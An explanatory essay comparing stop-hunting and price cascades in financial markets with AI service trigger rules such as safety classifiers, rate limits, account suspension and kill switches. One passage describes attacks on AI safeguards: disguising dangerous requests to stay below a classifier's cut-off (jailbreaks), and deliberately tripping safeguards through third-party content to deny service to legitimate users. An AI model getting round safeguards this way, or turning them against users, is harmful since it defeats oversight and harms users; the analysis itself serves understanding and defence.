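# Stop-hunting in financial markets and the deliberate triggering of AI safeguards and shutdown rules

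## What do a stop-loss order and an AI safeguard have in common?

Stop-hunting is trading to push a price to a level that triggers other people's automatic orders, in order to profit from the buying or selling those orders cause. It can work because the victims have committed in advance to act at a certain price, and other people can move the price.

Companies that run AI systems have made similar commitments. Their software refuses a request when a danger score passes a cut-off, turns away traffic above a set rate, and suspends accounts that trigger too many alarms. An adversary who could push one of those numbers over its threshold might turn the safeguard against the system's users. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on the details of the rules.

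### Stop-loss orders

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell at the market price once the price has fallen to a set level. Suppose an investor buys a share at 50 and places a stop at 45. If the share falls to 45, the broker sells at whatever price is then available, which might be 44.95 in a calm market or 42 in a fast one. The *Investor Bulletin* on these orders from the SEC, the US markets regulator, explains that the stop price triggers the sale but does not guarantee the sale price. It also warns that a brief move within the day can set off the order, so the investor might sell at 44 and then watch the share close at 49. Some brokers use only completed sales to decide whether the stop price has been reached, while others use quoted prices.

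Someone who has bet that a price will fall can place a stop order that buys once the price rises to a set level. An investor who worries about selling at 42 can use a stop-limit order, which sells only at a stated price or better but may not sell at all.

People use stop-loss orders instead of watching the price and deciding at the time partly because few can watch a price all day, and partly because they have reason to distrust their later decisions. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied about 190,000 traders at an online brokerage that required customers to set two limits at which they would sell each position, one for losses and one for gains. Most traders planned to get out after a small loss and hold on for a larger gain. But after losses they moved the loss limit further down, and after gains they sold before the price reached the gain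 limit.

The brokerage required these limits, so the trading data do not show how many people would have chosen them. Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments in which a total of 2,621 participants could accept or reject a series of fair gambles. More of them started gambling when they could bind themselves to a plan beforehand, which suggests that some people know about the weakness and want protection from it. Just as many started when they could make a plan but later abandon it, and most of them then abandoned it.

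So a stop-loss order that its owner reconsiders at 45 is not worth much. The order is useful because it removes the second thought. That is also what exposes the investor, since anyone who knows about the stop and can bring the price to 45 can count on the sale. (The sale may in turn push the price down to other people's stops, which is how a price cascade begins.)

### Automatic rules in AI services

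A stop-loss order is a trigger rule, which automatically sets off a fixed action when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Every trigger rule has four parts: the measured quantity, the threshold, the forced response (what the rule's owner must do), and whoever bears the effects of that response. For the stop-loss order, these are the market price, the level of 45, the sale, and the investor.

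AI developers commit in advance for a simpler reason than investors do. A popular model answers far more requests than any staff could read, and it has to answer within seconds. The developer therefore decides beforehand how requests should be handled and has software carry out those decisions.

The most common safeguard is a classifier, a model that scores requests or answers for danger and blocks those above a cut-off. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a documentation page for its Gemini models, describes one whose scores are visible. The filter gives each answer a probability of harm between 0.0 and 1.0 in categories such as harassment and dangerous content, and a separate severity score. Developers who build on the model choose how high a score must be before the filter blocks an answer, and on newer models the filter is off unless they turn it on. In one sample output, a blocked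 answer has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content.

In another of Google's samples, a user requests five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, with an instruction to be as mean as possible. The answer scores 0.72 for harassment, which counts as medium. The sample code blocks anything rated low or above, so the user receives nothing. If the code blocked only high scores, the user would have received the answer.

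Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable models, including the current Fable 5.2, but the response they force is milder. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, questions about virology or building attack software often trigger a classifier. In Anthropic's own apps, the software then normally passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. It refuses some other requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

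A rate limit caps how much a customer may use a service in a given period. Its purposes include preventing misuse and sharing out computing capacity. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out the limits for organisations that connect their own software to Claude. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation may send the Fable 5 models up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) of new input a minute. Requests beyond either limit return an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. An organisation on the lowest tier also loses the service once it has spent $500 in a calendar month, until the next month begins or it obtains a higher limit.

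Automatic suspension goes further, because it responds to a customer's record rather than a single request. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels receives an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI can also block a single end user if the organisation has attached an identifier to each one, but it says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier. Suspension is much slower than a stop-loss order, so the organisation has time to react before it loses access.

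The most drastic device is a kill switch, which stops a system entirely, either by human command or automatically. In much of the debate over kill switches, including over laws that would require them, people imagine a person giving the command, and a person can hesitate or ask questions. A kill switch is a trigger rule only if someone has set a condition that activates it automatically. For instance, an operator might program a system to halt when it loses contact with its monitors or when the number of alarms in an hour exceeds a set limit.

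| Rule | Measured quantity | Threshold | Forced response | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss order | Market price | The stop price (45 in the example) | Sale at the available price | The investor |
| Safeguard classifier (Claude Fable) | Danger score of what the model reads | A cut-off set by Anthropic | Switch to a weaker model, or refusal | The user |
| Rate limit (Claude) | Requests and tokens per minute | For example, 4,000 requests | Errors until capacity returns | The whole organisation |
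| Automatic suspension (OpenAI) | High-risk requests over time | Repeated high scores, usually for seven days | Loss of access | One end user or the whole organisation |
| Kill switch with an automatic condition | Whatever the operator monitors, such as alarms per hour | The operator's choice | Shutdown | Every user of the system |

One difference is that the investor both sets the stop and bears the result of the sale, whereas a company sets the threshold for the AI rules and its customers feel most of the effect. The company may lose business as well.

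### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless case that a safeguard treats as dangerous. The complaint to the universe is probably an example, since few people would call it harassment. A false negative is a dangerous case that the safeguard lets through. Some harmless requests look more alarming than some dangerous ones, so no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in Google's machine learning course, uses a spam filter to explain that raising the cut-off makes a classifier flag fewer cases, both correctly and incorrectly.

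Some invented numbers show the trade. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Cut-off | Dangerous requests blocked | Dangerous requests let through (false negatives) | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.80 avoids blocking 900 harmless requests but lets through an additional 15 dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a dangerous answer can do. At 0.50, the classifier wrongly blocks only about one harmless request in a hundred, but more than nine out of ten blocked requests are harmless because dangerous requests are so rare.

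Developers sometimes choose a safeguard's cut-off by first deciding how many refusals they can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic built against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. For several versions, Anthropic set the cut-off so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The final version flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

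Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. It launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that most of the people affected would be harmless, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests while letting through fewer dangerous ones than a looser cut-off would. Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, so a request does not have to be dangerous to set off the safeguard.

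Investors face much the same choice when they place a stop-loss order. If they bought a share at 50, a stop at 49 will sell it on an ordinary dip in the price. A stop at 35 will seldom trigger by accident, but it lets the loss grow to 15 before selling.

### Tripping a rule and staying below it

Someone can exploit a threshold by tripping it or by staying below it. Tripping means deliberately making someone else's trigger rule fire. Staying below means keeping one's own conduct just short of the threshold. A person who splits a large cash deposit into several small ones so that the bank will not report it is staying below. So is a person who disguises a dangerous request so that a classifier gives it a low score.

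In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) distinguish evading an AI safeguard from deliberately triggering it by the kind of error the attacker exploits. A jailbreak, which is an attempt to get past a model's safeguards, exploits false negatives. An attacker can also exploit false positives by causing a safeguard to reject harmless requests until legitimate users can no longer use the system, which is a form of denial of service. Zhang and colleagues note that research has concentrated on jailbreaks and largely overlooked attacks that exploit false positives. Most of the literature on attacking AI safeguards is therefore about how to avoid triggering them, so it is poor evidence on whether stop-hunting has a counterpart in AI.

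To trip a rule, an adversary must be able to move the quantity it measures. With a shared trigger, people can move that quantity even if they don't bear the forced response. Other triggers measure only a user's own conduct, so outsiders can't trip them. A market price is about as shared as a quantity can be, because anyone with enough money can move it by trading.

Stop-hunting is tripping a shared trigger for profit. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee, a forum of central banks and private firms, maintains a code of conduct for currency trading. The committee considers it unacceptable for a dealer who holds a client's stop-loss order to trade in a way "designed to move the market to the Stop Loss level". It also recognises that a dealer's ordinary risk management near the stop price may happen to set off the order, and asks the dealer to disclose this to clients. The price can move the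 same way in both cases, so the distinction depends on the dealer's purpose.

An older example comes from computer security. Many websites lock an account after several failed attempts to log in. *CAPEC-2*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack patterns, gives the example of an eBay bidder who gets a rival locked out in the final minutes of an auction and so wins without a counter-bid. The lock is meant to protect the rival's account, but another bidder can trigger it with failed log-ins and benefit from the rival's lockout.

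AI safeguards vary in whether people other than the user can affect the trigger, sometimes within a single product. A classifier that read only what the user typed would measure only that user's conduct. Anthropic's checks on the Fable models cover everything the model reads, including web search results, files and content from connected services, and the company warns users that content they did not type can cause a block. The user therefore shares the trigger with at least whoever wrote that content.

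Rate limits are shared by a smaller group. OpenAI sets them per organisation and project, not per individual user, so one busy colleague can use up an allowance that others need. If the organisation runs a public app on the model, the app's users share the limit too.

A suspension rule can be a shared trigger for one customer and not for another, depending on how each has set up its account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation has not given each end user an identifier, suspicious activity above set thresholds may lead OpenAI to suspend the entire organisation's access temporarily. If the organisation has assigned identifiers, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

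## How do stop-loss orders turn a small price move into a large one?

In a price cascade, the sales from some stop-loss orders push the price down to other people's stops. A cascade can start without anyone intending it.

### A cascade step by step

Suppose a share trades at 45.30, and buyers have standing offers to take 1,000 shares at each cent below that. A pension fund that needs cash sells 30,000 shares, which uses up the offers down to 45. At 45 there are stop-loss orders on 20,000 shares. Brokers sell those shares for whatever they can get, and the price drops to 44.80, where there are stops on another 30,000 shares. Selling those takes the price to 44.50. There are no more stops nearby, so the forced selling ends. The fund's sale lowered the price by 30 cents, and the stops added another 50.

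The fund was not trying to trigger anyone's stop-loss orders. Bad news, a false rumour or a typing error could equally have caused the first fall.

How far the price goes depends on how many stops lie close together and on how far each sale moves the price. If buyers had wanted only 500 shares at each cent, the first batch of stops would have lowered the price by 40 cents instead of 20. Bainier, Fyon and colleagues (2026), in *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback*, combine the two quantities in one condition. A cascade can run away when

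λΦ′(d) > 1

Here d is how far the price has fallen from a reference level, Φ′(d) is the volume of stop-loss selling that each further unit of decline triggers, and λ is how much each unit of selling lowers the price. In words, one more unit of decline triggers enough selling to lower the price by more than one unit.

Stop-loss orders amplify a fall even when each cent of decline triggers selling that lowers the price by less than another cent. If that selling takes off another half a cent, an initial fall of 10 cents grows to 20 cents in total (10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on). If it takes off nine-tenths of a cent, the total is 100 cents. If it takes off one cent or more, the price keeps falling until the stops run out or new buyers arrive.

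The speed of a price fall also matters in this model, because its traders set their stops at some percentage below a moving average of recent prices. In a slow decline, the average follows the price down and the stops move with it. In a sudden drop, the average lags behind, so the price can reach the stops and start a cascade even if a gradual decline of the same size would not. Speed matters only for stops that traders keep adjusting, since a stop left at 45 will execute however slowly the price reaches it. Bainier and colleagues did not fit the model to market data, so it shows how a runaway could happen but not how often one does.

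Osler (2002) argues in *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* that speculators would cut a cascade short by buying from the forced sellers at a good price if they knew where the stops were and had unlimited money. But usually only the customer and the dealer know about an individual stop. Other traders see heavy selling and may conclude that the sellers know something they don't, in which case they might sell as well.

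Osler quotes Deutsche Bank's account of a cascade in the dollar-yen market on 7 March 2002. Japanese investors began selling dollars aggressively, without any news prompting them. The dollar's fall through ¥130.50 triggered a first wave of stop-loss orders, and its fall through ¥130 triggered a second. Once the dollar was below ¥129.80, it dropped to ¥129.40 within seconds.

Some automatic orders work against the price move. A take-profit order sells once the price has risen to a set level, or buys once it has fallen to one. If there had been many take-profit orders to buy the share in the example at 44.80, brokers would have been buying as the stops were selling, and the fall might have ended there. Take-profit orders therefore cannot trigger one another in a cascade, which makes them a useful comparison for anyone trying to detect cascades in price data.

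### Why stops gather at the same prices

A cascade requires stop-loss orders with trigger prices close together. Osler had the complete record of stop-loss and take-profit orders at the Royal Bank of Scotland, a major currency dealer, from August 1999 to April 2000. The 9,655 orders were worth over $55 billion and were for trading dollars against yen, pounds and euros. About 43% were stop-loss orders.

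Osler looked at the last two digits of the exchange rate at which each customer wanted to trade. If customers had no favourites, each of the hundred possible endings would attract about 1% of orders. Almost 10% of orders had rates ending in 00, such as ¥123.00 to the dollar or $1.4300 to the pound. The orders that dealers went on to execute had this pattern, as shares of their value:

| Type of order | Just below (90 to 99) | Exactly 00 | Just above (01 to 10) |
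|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss, to buy | 6.9% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Stop-loss, to sell | 10.0% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Take-profit, to buy | 10.9% | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| Take-profit, to sell | 8.9% | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| *If spread evenly* | *10%* | *1%* | *10%* |

Take-profit orders clustered at round numbers, while stop-loss orders to buy clustered just above, so a rising rate would reach those buy orders shortly after passing the round number. Stop-loss orders to sell were twice as common just below round numbers as just above, although the share just below was only what an even spread would give. The pattern was clearer around rates ending in 50, where 16.3% of stop-loss sell orders were just below and 8.0% just above.

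The contrast between stop-loss and take-profit orders was sharper among the largest orders, which are the most likely to move a rate. Among stop-loss orders of $50 million or more, over 62% of the value lay within about ten points of a rate ending in 00, compared with 28% for take-profit orders. The largest stop-loss order was for almost $450 million, more than twice the size of the largest take-profit order. So a rate that crosses a round number can trigger a very large stop-loss order with no order of similar size to offset it. These data come from one bank, but it dealt with every major kind of customer, and Osler sees no reason to think its orders were unusual.

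*Currency Orders and Exchange-Rate Dynamics* (Osler, 2001), an earlier companion study, considers several reasons why people who want protection all choose the same few prices. Round numbers may take less mental effort. Trading manuals also say that rises and falls tend to stall at round numbers, and practitioners recommend placing a stop just beyond such a level. A trader who expects the pound to stall at $1.6600 might put a stop-loss buy order at $1.6605, so that it executes only if the expectation was wrong.

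The habit of placing orders near round numbers may also sustain itself, though this doesn't explain how it began. If take-profit orders at $1.6600 often turn the rate back, traders have reason to take profits there. They also have reason to place stops just above $1.6600 if the stops already there make the rate jump once it gets past.

### What exchange rates do after crossing a round number

Osler then tested whether exchange rates move faster where stops gather, using minute-by-minute quotes from January 1996 to April 1998 for the dollar against the German mark, the yen and the pound. Osler found each time a rate came within 0.01% of a round number (one ending in 00 or 50) and was past it 15 minutes later, and measured how far the rate had moved in those 15 minutes.

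An exchange rate that has just passed any level is likely to be moving already, so the raw figure means little. Osler therefore repeated the exercise with 10,000 sets of 30 arbitrarily chosen rates and compared the averages in successive periods of ten trading days.

| Exchange rate | Move after a round number | Move after an arbitrary number | Periods in which the round-number move was larger |
|---|---|---|---|
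| Dollar-mark | 0.061% | 0.054% | 51 of 58 |
| Dollar-yen | 0.069% | 0.060% | 33 of 57 |
| Dollar-pound | 0.049% | 0.046% | 36 of 58 |

The result for the mark is very unlikely to be chance. Osler also reports high significance for the yen, but that does not fit the table's count of 33 out of 57. A fair coin tossed 57 times would land heads at least 33 times about one time in seven. Either the reported significance or the count may be a misprint.

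The average effect is small. For the mark, the difference of 0.007 percentage points is about $70 on a $1 million position. But a small average can include rare large moves. Rates crossed round numbers about five times a day, while market participants told Osler that large cascades happened at most about once a week, so most of the crossings in the average probably involved no cascade.

Faster movement after a rate crosses a round number might only mean that one batch of stops fired and pushed the rate. To find out whether stops sometimes set off more stops, Osler compared their effect with that of take-profit orders, which should make a rate turn back where they cluster. The mark turned back at 59.3% of the round numbers it reached, compared with 54.8% of arbitrary numbers. If stops do set off more stops, their effect should be larger and last longer than that of take-profit orders. After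 15 minutes, it was larger for all three currencies. The extra movement after a crossing was also still statistically detectable an hour later, while the tendency to turn back faded within half an hour.

This is decent but indirect evidence for cascades. The order book dates from 1999 and 2000 and the exchange rates from 1996 to 1998, so Osler could not observe how the rate moved after a particular stop was executed. Osler infers that the stops caused the extra movement, partly by ruling out alternatives. For central bank intervention to explain the results, for instance, the banks would have had to resist a trend as it reached a round number and then join it once it had crossed. The yen results also barely changed when Osler excluded months with reports or official talk of intervention. The data don't show whether anyone set off stops on purpose, and Osler mentions this practice, which traders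 call "running the stops", only as market lore.

*Exchange Rate Response to Macro News* (Savaser, 2006) later compared 10,413 dollar-pound orders from the same bank with exchange rates from the same period, looking at the five minutes after scheduled US economic announcements. Customers placed unusually many stop-loss orders in the hours before an announcement, presumably to protect themselves. When they had placed more, the exchange rate reacted more strongly to the news, and the effect of the extra stops grew with the size of the surprise. Take-profit orders had no significant effect. Accounting for these orders improved the model's ability to explain the rate's movements by more than half.

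Customers may place more stop-loss orders when they expect a sharp price reaction, which would explain some of the link. However, Savaser found that the extra orders were unrelated to how surprising the news was. In these cases, the scheduled release of a government statistic started the price move.

### The US share market on 24 August 2015

The best-known recent dispute about stop-loss orders concerns the first minutes of trading on a Monday morning, after worry about China's economy had caused heavy selling in Asia and Europe. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the main findings of an SEC staff research note on what happened. At 9:30, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 and had risen above its opening price by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than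 a fifth of the companies in the index fell to at least 10% below their previous close.

Trading halted 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, according to The Star's *NYSE calls for coordination among exchanges to ease volatility* (2016). Circuit breakers cause these halts by pausing trading in a security when its price has moved by a set amount. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* adds that 1,058 of the halts were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people buy and sell like shares. One financial adviser had set stop-loss orders to limit losses to 15% but sold at losses of 30%.

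The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) partly blamed stop-loss orders. In the exchange's report on the day, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that market orders, which accept any price, accounted for 6.5 times as many shares in the first half hour as in an average July session. They wrote that many of these orders "appear" to have been stop-loss orders that had just triggered. The exchange itself soon stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

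The transcript of the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) contains some support for this view. Daniel Gray of the SEC staff described the unmatched orders that built up during halts on NYSE Arca, the main exchange for these funds. Market orders accounted for over 90% of the significant imbalances while prices were falling, and orders with a price limit accounted for over 90% while prices were recovering. This is roughly what we would expect if people sold automatically on the way down and made deliberate decisions on the way up.

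But a triggered stop becomes a market order, and public data don't distinguish it from any other market order. A frightened investor who told a broker to sell at any price would have added to the same total. Paul O'Donnell of Morgan Stanley told the committee that regulators would need non-public records to establish whether stops caused the surge. Gray also pointed out that the market was already down about 5% before the opening, and doubted that small investors' orders could explain that part of the fall.

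There was also a shortage of buyers. The SEC staff found that in the opening minutes, the number of shares traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had pulled back. Wilson and colleagues list several reasons, including the halts themselves, fear that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards, and the firms' own automatic risk limits. In the earlier example, this would mean fewer buyers at each cent, so a given sale would move the price further.

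CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug '15 Flash Crash?* (2016) reports the testimony of Dennis Dick, a trader, who called the stop orders and trading halts symptoms of a market in which too few buyers and sellers display their offers publicly. Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel Securities disagreed with almost everything Dick said, but he too accepted that market and stop orders had contributed to the volatility.

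Stops probably made the fall worse, though they did not start it. The fund lost 2.6 percentage points in five minutes and regained them in the next five, which looks more like selling outpacing buying than investors changing their minds about what US companies were worth. It is still unclear from the public evidence how much of the fall was due to stops.

### Simulated markets with and without stops

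A simulated market can be run with and without stop-loss orders, a comparison nobody can make for the real market that morning. *The Role of Stop-Loss Orders in Market Efficiency and Stability* (Liston, Gretton and Lensky, 2024) describes a simulation built from records of Bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance in November 2021. The standing offers to buy and sell came from the real market. Simulated traders bought or sold at random, at the times of real trades and in amounts drawn from past trades. In one version, they could also place stop-loss orders.

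Liston and colleagues report that adding stops raised average volatility by about 27%. On 20 November, the day they report in detail, their measure of volatility, the variance of returns, rose by more, from 1.68 to 2.76. Across 50 runs of that day, every market with stops was more volatile than any without them. Sudden large price jumps also appeared. These traders had no strategy, so the jumps came from chance runs of buying or selling that reached a group of stops.

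In another experiment, one trader placed an order five times as large as all the standing offers in the order book. A sale of this size raised volatility from 1.68 to 3.03 in the market without stops and from 2.76 to 9.79 with them. A purchase of the same size raised it less, to 2.14 without stops and 6.20 with them. Stops amplified the large shock as well as ordinary random trading, and the amount of amplification depended on whether the shock was a sale or a purchase.

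These effects may be larger or smaller in real markets. The simulated trades shift the price but never add or remove standing offers. The simulation therefore leaves out bargain hunters who buy after a crash, which probably exaggerates the cascade, and market makers who withdraw during a crash, which probably understates it. Liston and colleagues aim only for a qualitative account of how stops work.

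Market makers can greatly amplify a price move by withdrawing from the market. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) describes another simulated Bitcoin market, in which each market maker cancels its offers once recent volatility exceeds its own threshold. As the price falls, the market makers leave one after another, and each sale moves the price further. The simulation was designed to make withdrawal the main source of amplification, so it cannot establish how important withdrawal is in practice. But like stop-loss orders, these thresholds are trigger rules, and a burst of stop-loss selling could set them off.

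## When does it pay to push a price to someone else's trigger?

The pension fund in the earlier example set off stop-loss orders on 50,000 shares and gained nothing from them, because it wanted cash and had no plan to buy back. A stop-hunter sells in order to buy back at a lower price once the stops have fired. But the hunter's own purchases push the price up again, which may leave no profit.

### A stop-hunt step by step

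Suppose each share sold lowers the price by λ, each share bought raises it by λ, and these effects last. A share trades at 45.50, λ is 0.001, and there are stop-loss orders on 1,000 shares at 45. The hunter sells 500 shares, borrowing them if necessary.

1. The hunter's sale takes the price from 45.50 to 45, so the average sale price is 45.25.
2. The stops fire. Brokers sell 1,000 shares, which takes the price to 44.
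3. The hunter buys back 500 shares. This raises the price to 44.50, so the average purchase price is 44.25.

The hunter makes 1 per share, or 500 in total.

To put this generally, let q be the number of shares the hunter sells and Q the number that the stops sell. The hunter's average sale price is λq/2 below the starting price. The average repurchase price is λQ + λq/2 below it. The difference between them is λQ, so

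profit = q × λQ

The hunter's own effect on the price, λq/2, is the same on the way down and on the way up, so it cancels. If there are no stops at 45, Q is zero and the hunter buys back at 45.25, the same average price it sold at.

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, prove a more general version of that last point. If lasting price effects are proportional to the amount traded and stay the same over time, nobody can expect to profit just by buying and selling the same number of shares. Without proportionality, such profits are possible. For example, if purchases raised the price by more than equal sales lowered it, a trader could come out ahead by buying and then selling in many small steps. Assuming a constant λ rules out such profits, so the 500 in the earlier example must come from the stops.

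The investors who placed the stops pay for it. If they had sold their 1,000 shares without the hunter, the price would have gone from 45.50 to 44.50 and they would have received 45,000. Instead they sold between 45 and 44 and received 44,500. (Without the hunter they might not have sold at all, in which case their real loss depends on what the share does next.)

The result depends heavily on the price effects lasting. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) works through the opposite case, in which a trade affects the price only at the moment it happens. The hunter sells 500 shares at 45. The stops then sell 1,000 shares while the hunter buys 500, and the net sale of 500 gives a price of 45 again, so the hunter earns nothing. The hunter's profit is λq(Q − 2q), where q is the number of shares the hunter sells, Q is the number the stops sell, and λ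 is the price impact per share. To make a profit, the hunter therefore needs the stops to sell more than twice as many shares as the hunter did. With stops on 1,500 shares, the hunter would make 250.

Real price effects are partly lasting and partly temporary, and the balance between them can decide whether a trader who knows that a rival has to sell will hurt or help the rival. *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025) describes an earlier result in which the trader preys on the seller when the lasting effect is large enough, but supplies the seller with liquidity when that effect is small relative to the temporary one.

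### Costs, other buyers and failed pushes

The profit of 500 assumes that trading is free, that nobody else steps in and that the price reaches 45. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices cost the hunter 0.05 a share on each trade, selling and buying back 500 shares costs 50.

λ already includes the effect of traders who buy more as the price falls, but extra buyers, such as customers with take-profit orders just below the stops, may also buy from the forced sellers. If they take 400 of the 1,000 shares, the stops lower the price by 0.60 instead of 1, and the hunter's profit falls to 300, or 250 after trading costs. If they take all 1,000, the hunter loses the 50 in trading costs.

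The push may also fail to reach the trigger. Suppose the hunter has sold 400 shares and brought the price to 45.10 when another investor buys 200, which lifts it to 45.30. The hunter gives up and buys back the 400 shares. They sold for an average of 45.30 and cost an average of 45.50 to buy back, so the hunter loses 80, plus 40 in trading costs. A larger purchase by someone else, or good news about the company, would increase the loss.

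With a gain of 250 from success and a loss of 120 from failure, the hunt pays on average if it succeeds more than about one time in three. The hunter can only estimate the chance of success. Stops tend to gather near round numbers, which helps, but the hunter usually can't see how many there are or how many buyers are waiting below them.

### Preying on a trader who has to sell

The best-known model of this kind of trading is in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005). They define predatory trading as trading that causes or exploits other investors' need to reduce their positions. This definition is broader than stop-hunting because it includes taking advantage of a trader who was already in trouble.

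The model has a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors, such as pension funds. The long-term investors will hold more of an asset only at a lower price, and they do not try to profit from short-term swings. At some point one or more of the large traders must sell everything, perhaps because a lender has demanded repayment. The other large traders learn who is in trouble. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider both the case where these traders also learn the size of the position and the case where they don't.

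The problem persists because the large traders face two limits. Each can hold only up to a fixed amount, so they cannot keep buying until the price equals the asset's expected value. They also have to pay extra to trade beyond a certain speed.

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example there are two large traders, who each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10. Each share sold lowers the price by 1. The current price is 116, although both traders expect the share to be worth 140 eventually. When one of them has to sell, this happens:

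| | Distressed trader | Predator | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Holds 8 | Holds 8 | 116 |
| Both sell at the same speed | Sells 8 | Sells 8 | Falls to 100 |
| The predator buys back | Holds none | Buys 10 | Rises to 110 |

The predator wants to end up with as many shares as possible, but it first sells all it has because it knows the other trader's sales will soon make the shares cheaper. It keeps selling even below 110, where the price will settle. It sells its last share at an average of 101, as the price falls from 102 to 100, and can replace it at an average of 100.50.

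If the distressed trader had sold alone, the price would have dropped from 116 to 108 and the 8 shares would have raised 896. With the predator selling too, they raise 864. The difference of 32 equals the predator's gain compared with waiting for the sale to finish and then buying 2 shares. Long-term investors as a group lose nothing, since they buy and later sell the extra shares at the same prices.

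The formula for the stop-hunt would give 8 × 1 × 8 = 64, twice as much, because the stop-hunter finishes selling before the stops fire. This predator has to sell alongside the victim, so it profits from only half of the fall. If it could sell first, it would make the full 64. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest several reasons why that sometimes happens, for instance that a trader in difficulty puts off selling in the hope that prices recover.

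They also point out that the predator profits from the victim's effect on the price, not from its own. They prove that a trader with a given final position can choose when to trade as if its own trades did not move the price. The trader gains by selling before others sell and buying after they have sold. They use this to distinguish predatory trading from ordinary price manipulation, in which traders try to profit from price changes they cause themselves.

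The same is true of the hunter in the first example, who moved the price by 0.50 in each direction and earned nothing from it. The push matters only because it reaches the stops, so a hunter who is wrong about where the stops are gains nothing by moving the price.

### More predators, collusion and idle capital

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, having more predators generally leaves the victim better off if the predators' total capital stays the same. Each predator wants to buy back before the others have pushed the price up, so they start buying while the victim is still selling. The table uses their formula for cases in which a third of the large traders are in distress. In each case, the price starts at 116 and ends at about 113.3.

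| Predators | Distressed traders | Lowest price | Fall below the final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 110.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 112.5 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 9 | 113.1 | 0.3 |

Competition among predators does not fully protect the victim. If they start with large enough positions, the victim receives less than in a quiet sale, however many predators there are, because they drive the price down before the victim has sold much.

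Predators would do better if they agreed to keep selling until the victim has finished, as a single predator would. In the model they can't sustain this without an explicit agreement, because they don't see one another's trades and so can't punish anyone who buys early. Brunnermeier and Pedersen think tacit collusion might arise if predators could detect and punish early buying.

Predation stops if the other traders have enough idle capital. With two healthy traders and one in distress, this happens when each holds less than half of what it could. The healthy traders then compete for the shares from the start, and the price rises during the forced sale, so the distressed trader does best to announce it. But idle capital earns nothing, so traders will keep it available only if they can sometimes buy very cheaply in a crisis. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that there cannot always be enough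 idle capital, and that some predation is unavoidable in their model.

There is evidence that traders behave like this. Franzoni, Barbon and colleagues (2019), in *Brokers and order flow leakage*, studied large portfolio liquidations that temporarily depressed share prices, and identified the brokers who handled them. Those brokers' other clients were more likely to prey on the selling fund than to supply it with liquidity. These clients made about 0.25% over ten days and raised the fund's liquidation costs by 40%. That return is modest, even with good information about who was selling. The funds were already selling, so the predators did not have to pay to push the price down or risk the push failing.

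### Making the forced trade larger

A predator can also increase how much the victim has to trade. *Preying on Leveraged ETFs* (Zhao, 2026) studies funds that promise investors twice a share's daily return. Suppose such a fund has 100 from investors and 100 of borrowed money, all invested in that share. If the share falls by 10%, the fund holds 180 and still owes 100, so its investors have 80. To offer double the return the next day, it must hold only 160, so it has to sell 20 around the close. If the share rises, the fund has to buy, and anyone can work out these trades in advance.

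In May 2026 the Korean exchange listed sixteen funds of this type, including inverse funds, on the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. In the following weeks, the trades that such funds worldwide had to make in SK Hynix averaged 22.4% of all trading in the share. After bad overnight news, speculators could sell in the morning and buy back at the close, when the funds had to sell. The speculators' morning sales lowered the price further, so the funds had to sell even more.

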